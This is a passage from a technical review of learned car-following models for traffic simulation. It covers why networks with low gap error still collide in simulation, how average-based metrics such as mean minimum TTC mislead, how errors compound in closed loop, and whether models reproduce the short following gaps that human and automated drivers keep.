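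The network first processes each car's history at four time scales, from about 0.3 s to 2.3 s. A gate then mixes the four separately for each car and moment, because sudden braking shows up best at the short scales and steady cruising at the long ones. The next step, attention, includes a learned response delay between neighbouring cars. These delays add up along the line, so the model can relate the fifth car's current behaviour to the first car's earlier behaviour. Ma and Qu had modelled a reaction delay for a single follower, and this network extends the idea to the whole line.

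Wang, Ma and colleagues trained the model on HighD and then tested it on NGSIM without retraining. The average speed error was 1.32 m/s on one freeway and 1.25 m/s on the other. If an error of that size persisted in one direction for the full 3 s, the predicted position would be off by almost 4 m. These scores can't be compared with those of TransFollower or FollowNet, which are based on squared errors over 11 s or more. The researchers also added terms to the loss that penalise speed waves growing from car to car, rather than aiming mainly for the lowest error, because a prediction can be accurate for each car on average and still exaggerate how a small disturbance spreads down the line.

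## Why accurate models still collide in simulation

A car-following model can match recorded gaps closely and still run into its leader. In the FollowNet benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured both gap error and collisions. On DAS1, the first Safety Pilot set, the feedforward network had a squared gap error of 56 m², compared with 369 m² for the IDM. However, the network collided in 291 events, or 116 per 1,000, while the IDM had no collisions.

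### Collision counts in FollowNet

Chen and colleagues compared five models: the IDM, the feedforward network, the LSTM, the GHR stimulus-response formula from the 1950s, and a reinforcement-learning model whose reward includes a penalty for collisions. They tuned the IDM and GHR with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best of many candidate parameter sets. The tuning minimised the squared gap error, the same loss they used to train the feedforward network and the LSTM. The test set contains about 12,100 of the 80,908 events.

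The IDM, GHR and the reinforcement-learning model had no collisions on any dataset. The table shows the number of collisions for the other two models, with the rate per 1,000 events in brackets. It also shows the squared gap errors (in m²) for GHR and the reinforcement-learning model.

| Dataset | Test events | Feedforward collisions | LSTM collisions | GHR error | Reinforcement-learning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
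| HighD | 1,881 | 75 (39.9) | 7 (3.7) | 23.8 | 38.5 |
| Safety Pilot, first set (DAS1) | 2,499 | 291 (116.4) | 274 (109.6) | 549.7 | 199.4 |
| Safety Pilot, second set (DAS2) | 3,637 | 87 (23.9) | 56 (15.4) | 119.9 | 89.3 |
| Waymo | 216 | 10 (46.3) | 1 (4.6) | 45.5 | 33.9 |
| NGSIM | 289 | 1 (3.5) | 5 (17.3) | 62.2 | 46.9 |
| Lyft | 3,614 | 0 | 0 | 178.0 | 87.0 |

The preprint labels the same rates as per cent, but 116 collisions in every 100 events is impossible.

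Gap error predicts these collision counts poorly. On HighD, GHR and the feedforward network have nearly the same squared error, 23.8 and 24.1 m², but GHR never collided and the network collided 75 times. The LSTM's error is only 5% below the feedforward network's, but it collided only 7 times.

On DAS1, the typical gap error is 7.5 m for the feedforward network and 19.2 m for the IDM, while the average gap in the recordings is about 25 m. The two models probably err in different directions. A follower can fall behind by any distance, but it hits the leader once it is too close by the full length of the gap. A follower that is typically off by 19 m and never collides is therefore probably too far back most of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the absence of collisions on Lyft to that dataset's large gaps, which leave room for an error of several metres.

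A model can avoid collisions and still change its acceleration too abruptly to be suitable for driving. On HighD, the reinforcement-learning model's acceleration changed at an average rate of 33 m/s³, compared with 0.08 m/s³ for the feedforward network.

The two formulas' record is largely due to their mathematical form. The IDM's braking term rises without limit as the gap approaches zero. GHR divides the relative speed by a power of the gap, which has a similar effect. Formulas without such a term can produce collisions. When Hou and colleagues simulated 60 sequences of congested traffic, the three formulas with an enforced minimum distance, including the IDM, produced no collisions. The two without one led to collisions in two of the sequences, because the constant that scales their braking was sometimes too small. A plain neural network has no enforced minimum distance either. Its weights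 reflect the gaps that people kept, and nothing guarantees that it brakes much harder at 2 m than at 10 m.

The IDM's lack of collisions is also limited evidence of its safety. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a simulator test in which a leader brakes in front of an IDM follower. With default parameters, the follower never hit the leader because it kept very large gaps. The researchers therefore varied the parameters from timid to aggressive to include the short gaps seen in real traffic. They recorded the smallest gap in each run as well as any crashes. The IDM formula also has no braking limit, so in FollowNet the model may have avoided some collisions by braking harder than a real car can.

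*GenFollower* (2024), a later paper from the same research group, gives new scores for 100 of the Waymo events. Its feedforward network had the lowest squared gap error, 14.2 m², but collided in 30 of them, while the LSTM collided in two. In FollowNet, a feedforward network had collided in 10 of 216 Waymo events. The difference between the two feedforward networks is too large to be chance, so the collision rate may depend heavily on how the network was trained.

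*GenFollower* prompts the language model GPT-4 with a text description of the last 4 s, and GPT-4 returns the follower's speed half a second later. This model had no collisions and a squared error of 20.1 m². However, the prompt includes safety rules to keep the gap positive, to go slower than the leader when the gap is below 2.5 m, and to stop when it is below 1 m. In the published example, GPT-4's explanation describes the follower as slowly closing in, although the leader is faster and the gap is growing. The lack of collisions may therefore be due more to the rules than to GPT-4's reasoning.

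### Minimum TTC values of several hundred seconds

Chen and colleagues also report a "minimum TTC" for each model and treat higher values as safer. On DAS1, this measure disagrees with the collision counts:

| Model | "Minimum TTC" on DAS1 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 29.7 s | 0 |
| GHR | 31.6 s | 0 |
| Feedforward | 33.8 s | 291 |
| LSTM | 69.5 s | 274 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,107.2 s | 0 |

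These values can't be the lowest TTC in the whole test set. When a follower runs into its leader, the gap shrinks to zero while the closing speed is still positive, so TTC also falls to zero. A model with 291 collisions therefore has a lowest TTC of zero, not 33.8 s. Chen and colleagues give the formula for TTC at a single moment but don't explain how they combined the values across moments and events. They most likely took the minimum within each event and averaged these minimums over all events.

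The average of minimum time to collision (TTC) across events depends mostly on the calmest events. Suppose the minimum TTC is 4 s in nine out of ten events. In the tenth, the follower stays 30 m behind its leader and never closes in faster than 0.01 m/s, so the minimum is 3,000 s. The average is then 304 s. If those nine events had all ended in collisions, the average would still be 300 s.

*GenFollower* reports the same measure and interprets a value of 162 s as a long warning time before a potential collision. But a follower with a TTC of 162 s is hardly closing in on its leader, and the value does not show how the follower behaves when the leader brakes. The share of events in which TTC falls below a few seconds, or the smallest gap in each event, would be more useful.

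### Errors that feed back into the input

Errors accumulate in closed-loop simulation but not in one-step prediction. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Platoon trajectories generation*, measured the difference for an LSTM trained on recorded states. Its lowest error was 0.74 when its inputs came from the recording and 6.7 when they came from its own outputs. Further training reduced the first error but did not significantly reduce the second, which rose slightly towards the end.

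A small constant error in acceleration can cause a collision if nothing corrects it. If a network's acceleration is always 0.1 m/s² too high, the follower loses 11 m of gap in 15 s and 45 m in 30 s. A follower that starts 30 m behind a leader at the same speed would hit it after 24.5 s, too late for a 15 s test to detect.

A correct response to the gap cancels most of this error. Take a follower with this simple rule, in which the last term is the unwanted bias:

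acceleration = 0.05 × (gap − desired gap) + 0.5 × (leader's speed − follower's speed) + 0.1

As the gap shrinks, the first term becomes negative and counteracts the bias. When the gap is 2 m too short, the first term is −0.1 and cancels the bias. The follower then stays 2 m too close indefinitely but does not collide. If the follower responds only to the speed difference, it settles at a speed 0.2 m/s above the leader's and keeps getting closer.

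| Follower's response | Gap lost after 15 s | Gap lost after 30 s | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 m | 45 m | Shrinks ever faster |
| To speed difference only | 2.6 m | 5.6 m | Shrinks by 0.2 m every second |
| To speed difference and gap | 1.6 m | 1.9 m | Settles at 2 m |

With a gap coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the follower would settle 10 m too close. A neural network has no explicit gap coefficient, but the equivalent is how much its output changes when only the gap changes.

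Recordings may not teach a network well how to recover from a short gap, because most drivers keep their gap within a certain range at a given speed, leaving few examples of recovery from a much shorter one. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) describe the resulting cycle, in which prediction errors accumulate and carry the vehicle into states outside the training data. This mismatch between training and use is usually called covariate shift. If the network responds too weakly in those states, the gap keeps shrinking.

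Short tests hide the problem. *FollowGen* (2024), a later model for predicting the follower's path, was compared with its rivals over 3 to 5 s. In 5 s, a bias of 0.1 m/s² moves the follower by only 1.25 m. Chen and colleagues tested longer events by repeating their HighD experiment with events of 30 s:

| Model | Squared gap error, 15 s | Squared gap error, 30 s | Collisions per 1,000, 15 s | Collisions per 1,000, 30 s |
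|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHR | 23.8 | 49.3 | 0 | 0 |
| IDM | 27.5 | 46.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedforward | 24.1 | 33.4 | 39.9 | 86.3 |
| LSTM | 22.9 | 31.2 | 3.7 | 71.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 38.5 | 53.5 | 0 | 0 |

On the longer events, the same two models collide as in the shorter test, and the LSTM again has the lowest gap error. Chen and colleagues describe the outcomes of the two tests as similar, but the feedforward network's collision rate more than doubles and the LSTM's is 19 times as high, although the LSTM's squared gap error rises by only 36%. The two formulas still don't collide, even though their gap errors are much larger than the networks'.

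The longer test has only 197 events, and the LSTM collided in 14 of them. That is enough to rule out chance, but not to separate the effect of the longer duration from the effect of different traffic. The HighD drones filmed about 420 m of road, so a car that stays in view for 30 s averages at most 14 m/s (50 km/h), well below the dataset's usual 80 km/h. The 30 s events therefore come from slower and probably denser traffic. Accumulating error would produce such a rise in collisions, but shorter gaps might too.

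### What an average error leaves out

The squared gap error includes no separate penalty for a collision. Suppose that one of 100 simulated events ends in a collision, and that during its last second the recorded gap is 5 m and the simulated gap is zero. The squared error is then 25 m² for ten of the 15,000 time steps, which adds 0.017 m² to the average. The feedforward network's average on HighD is about 24 m², so a change in the weights that causes this crash but lowers the error elsewhere by 0.1% would count as an improvement. The simulation also lets cars pass through each other. If the follower drives through the leader, the gap becomes negative and the error keeps growing smoothly.

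Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues, who proposed a new way to compare driver models in 2026, call the usual practice of assessing models by their error distributions "intrinsically flawed". A partial remedy is to penalize collisions when fitting a model. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) does this for the parameters of car-following formulas and reports the collision rate alongside the gap and speed errors.

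Training on squared error may also cause collisions, because it pulls a model towards an average of different drivers' reactions. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides a rough test. It compares a driving network trained on squared error with diffusion models, which learn a whole distribution of actions, on four simulated NGSIM roads where the IDM controls the other cars. The squared-error network crashed in 6.5% of runs, two ordinary diffusion models in 6.3% and 6.4%, and the paper's own method in 4.0%. Predicting a distribution instead of an average therefore made almost no difference by itself.

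A collision penalty also affects training only in dangerous states, and near-crashes are rare in the recordings, partly because the same-leader rule removes cut-ins. Suppose one event in 1,000 contains two seconds of emergency braking at a short gap. At 150 rows per event, that is 20 rows out of 150,000, or 0.013% of the training examples. Because training averages the gradient over many examples, ordinary following almost entirely determines the weights.

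Systems with much richer inputs also collide in simulation. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests of UniAD and VAD, two networks that plan a car's path from camera images, in staged encounters with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. UniAD collided in 89% of the runs and VAD in 93%. These encounters are harder than everyday driving, so the rates are not comparable with FollowNet's, but they show that a model can score well on recorded driving and still collide often in emergencies.

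### Copying the last acceleration

A car's acceleration changes little in a tenth of a second. If a network's inputs include the follower's previous acceleration, or recent speeds that reveal it, the network can score well on one-step prediction by repeating that value and ignoring the leader.

Suppose two cars are driving at 30 m/s with a gap of 50 m when the leader starts to brake at 3 m/s². The recorded driver does nothing for one second, increases the braking steadily from 0 to 3 m/s² over the next second, and then holds it, stopping about 5 m behind the leader. A network that always repeats the previous acceleration is wrong by 0.3 m/s² at the ten time steps when the braking increases and right at all the others. Its mean squared error over the first 10 s is 0.009. A network that responds to the leader correctly but is off by 0.3 m/s² in a random direction at every step has an error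 of 0.09, ten times as large.

In closed-loop simulation, the second network brakes and stops. The first network takes its own last output, zero, as input, so it returns zero again and never brakes. Its car hits the leader after 5.8 s.

Smoothing the data can strengthen a model's tendency to repeat recent accelerations, because it makes neighbouring accelerations more alike. *LaWanle* describes the same effect in path planning, where scoring by position error on nuScenes, a widely used dataset recorded from cars, rewards a model for extrapolating the car's own motion.

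Copying the previous acceleration can't explain the collisions of FollowNet's feedforward network, which receives only the current gap, speed and relative speed. The LSTM could copy, since its inputs show how the follower's speed has changed. In the shuttle study, where the models received the previous acceleration, Favero and Elefteriadou found that the feedforward and tree-based models captured short-term acceleration well but were more prone to cumulative errors over longer periods. That pattern fits copying, but ordinary accumulation of errors could also produce it. To distinguish the two, one could keep the follower's history fixed, make the leader brake, and check whether the model's output changes.

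### Training on the model's own outputs

If a network fails in states that its own errors create, one remedy is to train it on those states. But the correct output is hard to determine, because the recorded driver was never in them. In DAgger, a method from robotics, an expert labels each new state with the right action. Yadav and Meisen consider this too laborious for large-scale driving data.

A less demanding method keeps the recorded path as the target but measures the error in position instead of acceleration. A simulated follower that has drifted 5 m too close will stay too close if it copies the driver's acceleration. To reduce its position error, it has to drop back, so the training rewards recovery.

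Lin and colleagues did this with scheduled sampling. At each simulated step, the program randomly takes the LSTM's next input from either the recording or the LSTM's own previous output. At first nearly all inputs are recorded, because an untrained network's outputs are useless. In their best schedule, the share of recorded inputs falls to one half after 25 passes through the data and to almost zero after 50. They also trained the network on lines of five cars, in which each simulated car follows the simulated car ahead, so that the network learns to cope with errors passed down the line.

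The training data were 3,752 lines of cars from the NGSIM data for I-80, and the test data were 73 lines from another lane. Each simulation ran for 20 s. The errors are differences in position, reported without a unit.

| Model | Mean error | Mean of the largest error in each line |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 17.2 | 58.5 |
| LSTM | 25.1 | 76.5 |
| LSTM trained on lines of cars | 17.1 | 56.9 |
| LSTM with scheduled sampling | 15.4 | 51.9 |
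| LSTM with both | 13.5 | 46.3 |

Together, the two changes cut the largest error by almost 40% and the mean error by 46%. The ordinary LSTM was worse than the IDM, even though the IDM's parameters came from an earlier paper and were not fitted to these data. Scheduled sampling contributed more than training on lines of cars, and the exact schedule seems to matter little. Mean errors for the three gradual schedules were between 13.5 and 14.2, and using the network's own outputs from the start also gave 14.2. Two versions of what appears to be the same set-up, training on lines of cars with recorded inputs only, scored 15.7 and 17.1, so differences below about 1.5 may be noise.

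Lin and colleagues measured position errors but not collisions. They describe the safety of neural car-following models as an unsolved problem because it is hard to teach a network a physical rule such as "no collision" from recorded data.

Yadav and Meisen counted collisions, but their model predicts a car's whole path, including turns, rather than only its distance to a leader. The model predicts the next 6 s, the simulated car carries out the first part, and the model predicts again from where the car ends up. In training, each recording provides three starting points. One comes from the data, and the model reaches the other two, at 2 s and 4 s, by its own driving. The target from all three is the recorded path.

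The comparison model was trained only on recorded starting points. Yadav and Meisen tested both models on nuScenes and on DeepScenario, a set of drone recordings of busy intersections, and varied the interval between predictions. The figures are the percentage of 6 s simulations that had a collision.

| Time between predictions | nuScenes, recorded states only | nuScenes, own outputs added | DeepScenario, recorded states only | DeepScenario, own outputs added |
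|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 s | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| 3.0 s | 2.69 | 2.49 | 2.07 | 1.31 |
| 2.0 s | 2.49 | 2.18 | 3.19 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 s | 2.53 | 2.06 | 5.88 | 1.51 |
| 1.0 s | 2.74 | 2.00 | 10.13 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 s | 3.95 | 3.10 | 14.04 | 5.81 |

When the model predicts the full 6 s at once, it never starts from a state it produced itself, and training on recorded states alone gives nearly the same collision rate as training on the model's own outputs. With shorter intervals between predictions, the model receives newer information about traffic but relies more often on its own earlier outputs. At the intersections, this reliance outweighs the benefit of newer information for the model trained only on recorded states, and its collision rate rises tenfold. At an interval of 1 s, training the model on its own outputs reduces collisions by 27% on nuScenes and 79% on DeepScenario.

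On nuScenes, the two models' distances from the recorded path were nearly identical at every interval, even where their collision rates differed by a quarter. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) reports a similar comparison with predictions every 0.5 s. Both kinds of training had the same collision rate at the start of the simulation, and the difference grew as it went on, as one would expect if the benefit comes from errors accumulating more slowly.

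Some collisions in these tests may not be the model's fault, because the surrounding vehicles replay their recorded paths and don't brake for a car in the wrong place. But training the model on its own outputs clearly doesn't solve the whole problem. Its collision rate at the intersections still nearly triples when the interval falls from 1 s to 0.5 s, and a car-following controller typically computes a new acceleration every 0.1 s.

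## Whether learned models keep the gaps that people keep

A network that copies recorded drivers also copies their gaps, so its safety depends partly on how safe those gaps were. On motorways, most drivers follow more closely than a worst-case stopping calculation allows, and their shortest gaps are far below their average. A learned model can match the average gap but fail to reproduce the short ones, where a crash is most likely.

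### How closely people follow

Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, measured time gaps in the Safety Pilot data, using 98 cars with forward cameras. They kept about 161,000 following events, each longer than 50 s, at speeds above 36 km/h and without lane changes or cut-ins. They then calculated each driver's mean time gap:

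| Road type | Average of drivers' means | Middle half of drivers | Average of drivers' shortest 2.5% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1.42 s | 1.21 to 1.60 s | 0.44 s |
| Local road | 2.07 s | 1.77 to 2.33 s | 0.80 s |

The last column gives the time gap that a driver goes below only 2.5% of the time. On highways, this limit is about 1 s below the average driver's mean gap. Differences between drivers are smaller. According to the fitted distribution, the closest-following 2.5% of drivers have mean gaps below 0.95 s, about 0.5 s under the average. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* reports a similar pattern from a driving simulator, where desired time gaps varied more within one person's drive than between people.

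Attention is one likely reason that a single driver's behavior varies. Hou and colleagues reviewed cabin video of moments when drivers departed from the formulas and identified distraction and driving with momentum as possible causes. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (Kashifi, 2025) adds workload to a version of the IDM. The model measures the demand of the driving task by dividing the driver's desired gap by the actual gap. When demand exceeds the driver's capacity in the model, cautious drivers slow down or drop back, while risk-takers continue as before. A network that receives only gaps and speeds can't distinguish a distracted driver from one who is taking a risk.

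Time gaps also change with speed. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, had 11 drivers follow a car on a test track in 109 runs. They describe the time gap T as the sum of two random parts:

T = G + E

G follows a normal distribution and represents routine following. E follows an exponential distribution and represents occasional extra caution, which gives the distribution of gaps a long tail towards large values. This tail grows with speed above roughly 24 km/h. At the short end, by contrast, the gap that drivers exceed 95% of the time rises almost linearly with speed. A model that reproduces the long tail therefore may not reproduce the short gaps.

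Drivers usually start braking long before a collision is close. In the data of Huang and colleagues, the time to collision (TTC) at the start of braking averaged about 22 s on both road types, and the most common value was about 12 s. At a gap of 30 m, a TTC of 22 s means a closing speed of only 1.4 m/s.

### Whether human gaps are safe

Driving instructors in many countries advise a time gap of two seconds. Under the fitted distribution, about 97% of drivers average less than that on highways, compared with slightly less than half on local roads.

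The next table applies the stopping calculation from the motorway example to the highway values. As before, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the leader brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower brakes at 6 m/s² after a 1 s delay.

| Time gap | Gap at 30 m/s | Stopping margin | What the value represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 s | 13.2 m | −35.6 m | A typical driver's shortest 2.5% |
| 1.21 s | 36.3 m | −12.5 m | A quarter of drivers average less |
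| 1.39 s | 41.7 m | −7.1 m | The median driver's average |
| 1.60 s | 48.0 m | −0.8 m | A quarter of drivers average more |
| 2.00 s | 60.0 m | +11.3 m | The two-second advice |

More than three quarters of drivers keep an average highway gap too short to avoid a collision if the car ahead made a full emergency stop. Yet human drivers crash about twice per million miles, or once every 800,000 km, according to *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

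Short gaps rarely lead to crashes because leaders rarely brake that hard. Huang and colleagues also looked at how hard each driver braked, and the threshold for the hardest 2.5% of braking averaged 2.8 m/s² on highways. If a leader brakes at this rate and the follower responds as in the table, the gap shrinks by less than 3 m before the follower is slower than the leader, so even a gap of 13.2 m is long enough.

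A distracted follower who takes 3 s to react instead of 1 s needs a gap of almost 24 m to stop in time under the same gentle braking. A driver at the median gap still stops in time, but one 13.2 m behind the leader does not. Even when the leader brakes gently, therefore, short human gaps are safe only if the follower is paying attention.

An automated vehicle that reacts faster than a human driver can stop safely with a shorter gap. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, the emergency stop in the table requires a gap of 27.75 m. The median driver's gap is almost 14 m longer than that, but the 13.2 m gap is still more than 14 m too short. Copying average human gaps may therefore be reasonable for a fast-reacting controller with good brakes, but copying the shortest ones is not.

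### How a network averages two drivers

Suppose the training data come from two drivers at 30 m/s behind a leader at the same speed. One wants a gap of 24 m (0.8 s) and the other a gap of 60 m (2 s). Both correct their gap by the same rule:

acceleration = 0.05 × (gap − desired gap) + 0.5 × (leader's speed − follower's speed)

When both cars travel at the same speed, the last term is zero. At a gap of 42 m, the close follower then accelerates at 0.9 m/s² and the cautious driver slows at 0.9 m/s². A network whose inputs don't identify the driver minimizes squared error by outputting the average, which is zero. At 30 m the two drivers choose +0.3 and −1.5 m/s², so the network outputs −0.6 m/s² and the gap widens. The network settles at a gap of 42 m behind a leader at constant speed.

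| | The two drivers | Two copies of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 24 m and 60 m | 42 m and 42 m |
| Mean gap | 42 m | 42 m |
| Share of time gaps below 1 s | 50% | 0% |
| Crashes if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² | One of two | None |
| Crashes if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² | One of two | Both |

The network reproduces the mean gap exactly but gets the crash count wrong in both cases. Because leaders brake at 6 m/s² more often than at 8 m/s², a traffic simulation that used this network would probably produce too few crashes overall.

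The example assumes that both drivers spend time at the same gaps. If the close follower were always at 24 m and the other always at 60 m, the gap would identify the driver, and the network could learn to hold either gap. But real drivers' gaps vary so much that they overlap. Giving the network a memory of the last second helps only a little, because one second of steady following looks much the same for both drivers.

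### A network that predicts a range of accelerations

A network can output a distribution of accelerations instead of a single value, and draw from it at every step. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Learning-based Stochastic Driving Model for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* with an LSTM that returns 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%. In a given situation, the driver's acceleration is below the 5% quantile 5% of the time.

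To learn quantiles, the network needs a different loss, called the pinball loss. For quantile p, with recorded value y and prediction q, it is:

loss = p × (y − q) if y is at least q

loss = (1 − p) × (q − y) if y is below q

For p = 0.05, a prediction that is 1 m/s² too low adds 0.05 to the loss, and one that is 1 m/s² too high adds 0.95. The total loss is smallest when 5% of the recorded values lie below the prediction.

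Liu and colleagues used about 390 hours of highway car-following data from 86 Safety Pilot drivers, all of it at speeds above 72 km/h. They trained a separate network for each of the 66 drivers with at least two hours of data, and one network on everyone's data. The individual network had a lower loss than the pooled one for 60 of the 66 drivers, which fits the two-driver example.

Separate networks can also reproduce lasting differences between drivers, which independent random draws at each step can't. Suppose a model adds an independent random error of typically 0.5 m/s² to the acceleration every 0.1 s. The errors mostly cancel, so after 10 s the speed is typically off by only 0.5 m/s. A driver who consistently accelerates 0.5 m/s² more than average would be 5 m/s faster than average by then.

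The researchers then simulated a three-mile single-lane highway and compared the simulated traffic with the recordings. They used an IDM with random noise in the acceleration as a baseline. The figures are cross-entropies, so lower values mean a closer match.

| Distribution | Quantile LSTM | IDM with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.095 | 0.117 |
| Gap | 0.448 | 0.924 |
| Time gap | 0.448 | 0.762 |

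The LSTM comes closer on all three, and clearly closer on gaps. But cross-entropy weights each part of the distribution by how often it occurs, so the shortest 1% of gaps has little influence on the score. The model also has no quantile below 5%. Below that, the probability of hard braking comes from the normal curve that the researchers use to smooth the quantiles, rather than from the recorded braking. They did not test whether the model produces realistic crashes and near-crashes, which they name as a limitation.

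### The Michigan driving environments

In *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of Michigan dissertation, Yan (2023) asks whether simulated traffic still has realistic speeds and gaps after several minutes. For the first model, Yan counted how often drivers chose each acceleration for every combination of speed, gap and closing speed in about 8,200 hours of highway driving. Simulated vehicles draw their accelerations from these counts, without a neural network.

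So each step is close to the data, but small errors accumulate. Yan simulated a three-lane highway for 15 minutes and compared the last five minutes with the recordings. The Hellinger distance in the table is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Model | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.694 | 0.636 |
| IDM with noise | 0.327 | 0.655 |
| Recorded accelerations | 0.786 | 0.237 |
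| Recorded accelerations, adjusted | 0.152 | 0.199 |

Another table in the dissertation gives somewhat different values for some models. The IDM vehicles kept to a narrow range of speeds and gaps, while real drivers varied much more. The unadjusted counts gave fairly realistic gaps but the least realistic speeds of the four.

To correct the speeds, Yan treated each vehicle's speed as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If P contains the probabilities of moving from one speed to another, the long-run speed distribution π satisfies:

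πP = π

The adjustment is meant to change the acceleration probabilities as little as possible while making π equal to the recorded speed distribution. The match to recorded speeds improved greatly, but the match to recorded gaps improved only slightly because the adjustment did not target the gap distribution. The comparison covers the whole range of gaps and does not test short gaps separately.

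Yan's second model, NeuralNDE, is a Transformer-based network that moves all the vehicles in a scene together. Yan tested it mainly on a roundabout in Ann Arbor and reports realistic crash rates, types and severities, and realistic distances between vehicles in near misses. This tests rare events much more directly than comparing average gaps does. However, extra modules in the system control how often dangerous situations turn into crashes, so its realistic crash rate is partly due to them. Entering a roundabout is also a different task from following a leader on a motorway.

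### Power-law tails

Chen, Huang and colleagues object to simulators that reach a realistic crash rate only by scaling down the number of crashes they produce. They suspect the problem is the distribution of the random errors. Most stochastic driver models use a normal distribution, which makes large deviations extremely rare.

In their model, an LSTM predicts the mean and standard deviation of the next acceleration, 0.2 s ahead. The researchers subtract the predicted mean from the recorded acceleration and divide by the predicted standard deviation. The result, x, says how many predicted standard deviations the driver was away from the expected behaviour. They found that its size follows a shifted power law:

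probability that |x| exceeds z = (1 + z/a)^(1/k)

Here a is a positive scale and k is a negative number that determines how slowly the probability falls. For the Waymo data, a is 4.11 and k is −0.23, so the probability that |x| exceeds 5 is 3.1%. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it is about 1 in 1.7 million. Across all the human and automated datasets, the normal distribution underestimated the probability of such deviations by a factor of 71,000 on average, while the power law was off by about 12%.

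Much of this difference comes from the scale of the prediction rather than the shape of the tail. An event with a probability of 3.1% per step happens about every six seconds, too often to be a rare emergency. The fitted curve for Waymo has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the LSTM predicted about half of the real spread. A normal distribution with the correct spread would give 1.6%, about half the fitted value. The shape matters further out, where the power law gives deviations above 20 a probability of about 1 in 2,200, while the corrected normal distribution gives them a probability of almost zero.

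The researchers also tested both error distributions in simulated traffic. With normally distributed errors, vehicles based on the German HighD data drove 35.3 million miles without a crash, while the human rate of two crashes per million miles would have produced about 70. With power-law errors, they crashed 3.1 times per million miles, which is not significantly different from the human rate. Automated vehicles based on the Waymo data crashed 1.3 times per million miles with power-law errors, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 in the real world.

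Both power-law rates came from the simulation without later correction, but the evidence is thin. The reported test statistic for human drivers corresponds to only about four crashes in 1.3 million miles, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from about one to eight per million miles. The power law also describes accelerations, and the researchers did not compare the simulated gaps with recorded ones. A simulation whose gaps are too long and whose random accelerations are too violent can still produce a realistic number of crashes.

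Another way to study rare events is to train on them. In *Modeling Interactive Car-Following Behaviors of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Pu, Xie and Guo selected 150 cases in which an automated car's time to collision with its leader was below 10 s. Their reinforcement-learning model reproduced distances with a typical error of about 0.3, lower than the other models they tried. However, they judged it by average error rather than by how often it produced the shortest gaps. Many of the cases may also have been ordinary following, because the 10 s threshold is not far below the 12 s at which drivers commonly start to brake.

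### Plotting closing speed against time gap

A distribution of gaps doesn't show whether drivers were closing in on their leader. Siebinga and colleagues therefore use a method from human-factors research and plot the inverse TTC against the time gap, so that each following event becomes a curve. A follower who holds a steady gap stays at a single point where the inverse TTC is zero. When the follower closes in, the inverse TTC becomes positive and the time gap shrinks. After the follower brakes, the inverse TTC turns negative and the time gap grows again.

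People never hold a gap perfectly, so on a plot of time gap against inverse time-to-collision (TTC), their curves circle around a preferred time gap. The dangerous area is where the time gap is short and the inverse TTC is high. A model can have realistic averages for both measures and still enter this area more often than people do.

In the case study, Siebinga and colleagues tested a model that learns a reward function from a driver's behaviour and then chooses actions to maximise it. They trained a separate copy on each of 3,279 lane changes from HighD, then tested each copy in the situation it had learned from, with perfect information about the other cars' movements. Even so, 27% of the copies collided and 15% left the road. A further 18% stayed behind the leader instead of changing lanes.

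Most of the copies that stayed behind the car ahead did not circle around a preferred time gap as people do. Their curves looked more like the approach to a lane change, even though they did not make one. The copies that changed lanes did so at shorter time gaps and higher inverse TTC than the human drivers, though the average differences were small compared with the variation between drivers.

The case study is a weak test of car-following models because all the training examples were lane changes and the human following curves came from other drivers. But the plots showed a difference in behaviour that an average gap error would not have shown, and researchers could apply the same method to a network trained on following.

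### Measured gaps of automated vehicles

Adaptive cruise control keeps more uniform gaps than people do. Zhou, Jin and colleagues compared their human data with recordings of 22 production cars from five European test campaigns. The automated cars' short and long gaps both grew almost linearly with speed, as expected with a constant time gap. The human drivers' long gaps grew more steeply above a speed that varied by driver from about 14 to 34 km/h. These results describe the shape of the gap distributions and don't show that automated cars follow more closely on average.

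For *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) filmed robotaxis from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. When a queue moved off at a green light, the robotaxis passed the reference line about 2 s after the human-driven car ahead, with little variation. In an earlier traffic-camera study, the average for human drivers fell from 2.31 s for the second car in the queue to 1.86 s for the sixth. The robotaxis were therefore about as quick as people, but the sample contains only seven robotaxis. These times also include the time taken to cover a car's length and are not directly comparable with time gaps on a motorway.

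In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which researchers often use to model automated driving, all 169 corresponding times for automated cars were longer than those of the Phoenix robotaxis. Zhang, Chung and colleagues also compared how followers braked to a stop and found that five of the 38 Phoenix sequences contained behaviour that was very unlikely based on the dataset. They conclude that the dataset has too few short headways and abrupt decelerations.

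Changes in the software may explain part of the difference, since the dataset's recordings date from before 2021. The company also smoothed the recorded paths using measurements from before and after each moment, which can hide sudden braking. In either case, a network trained on the dataset would learn calmer driving than the researchers filmed in Phoenix.

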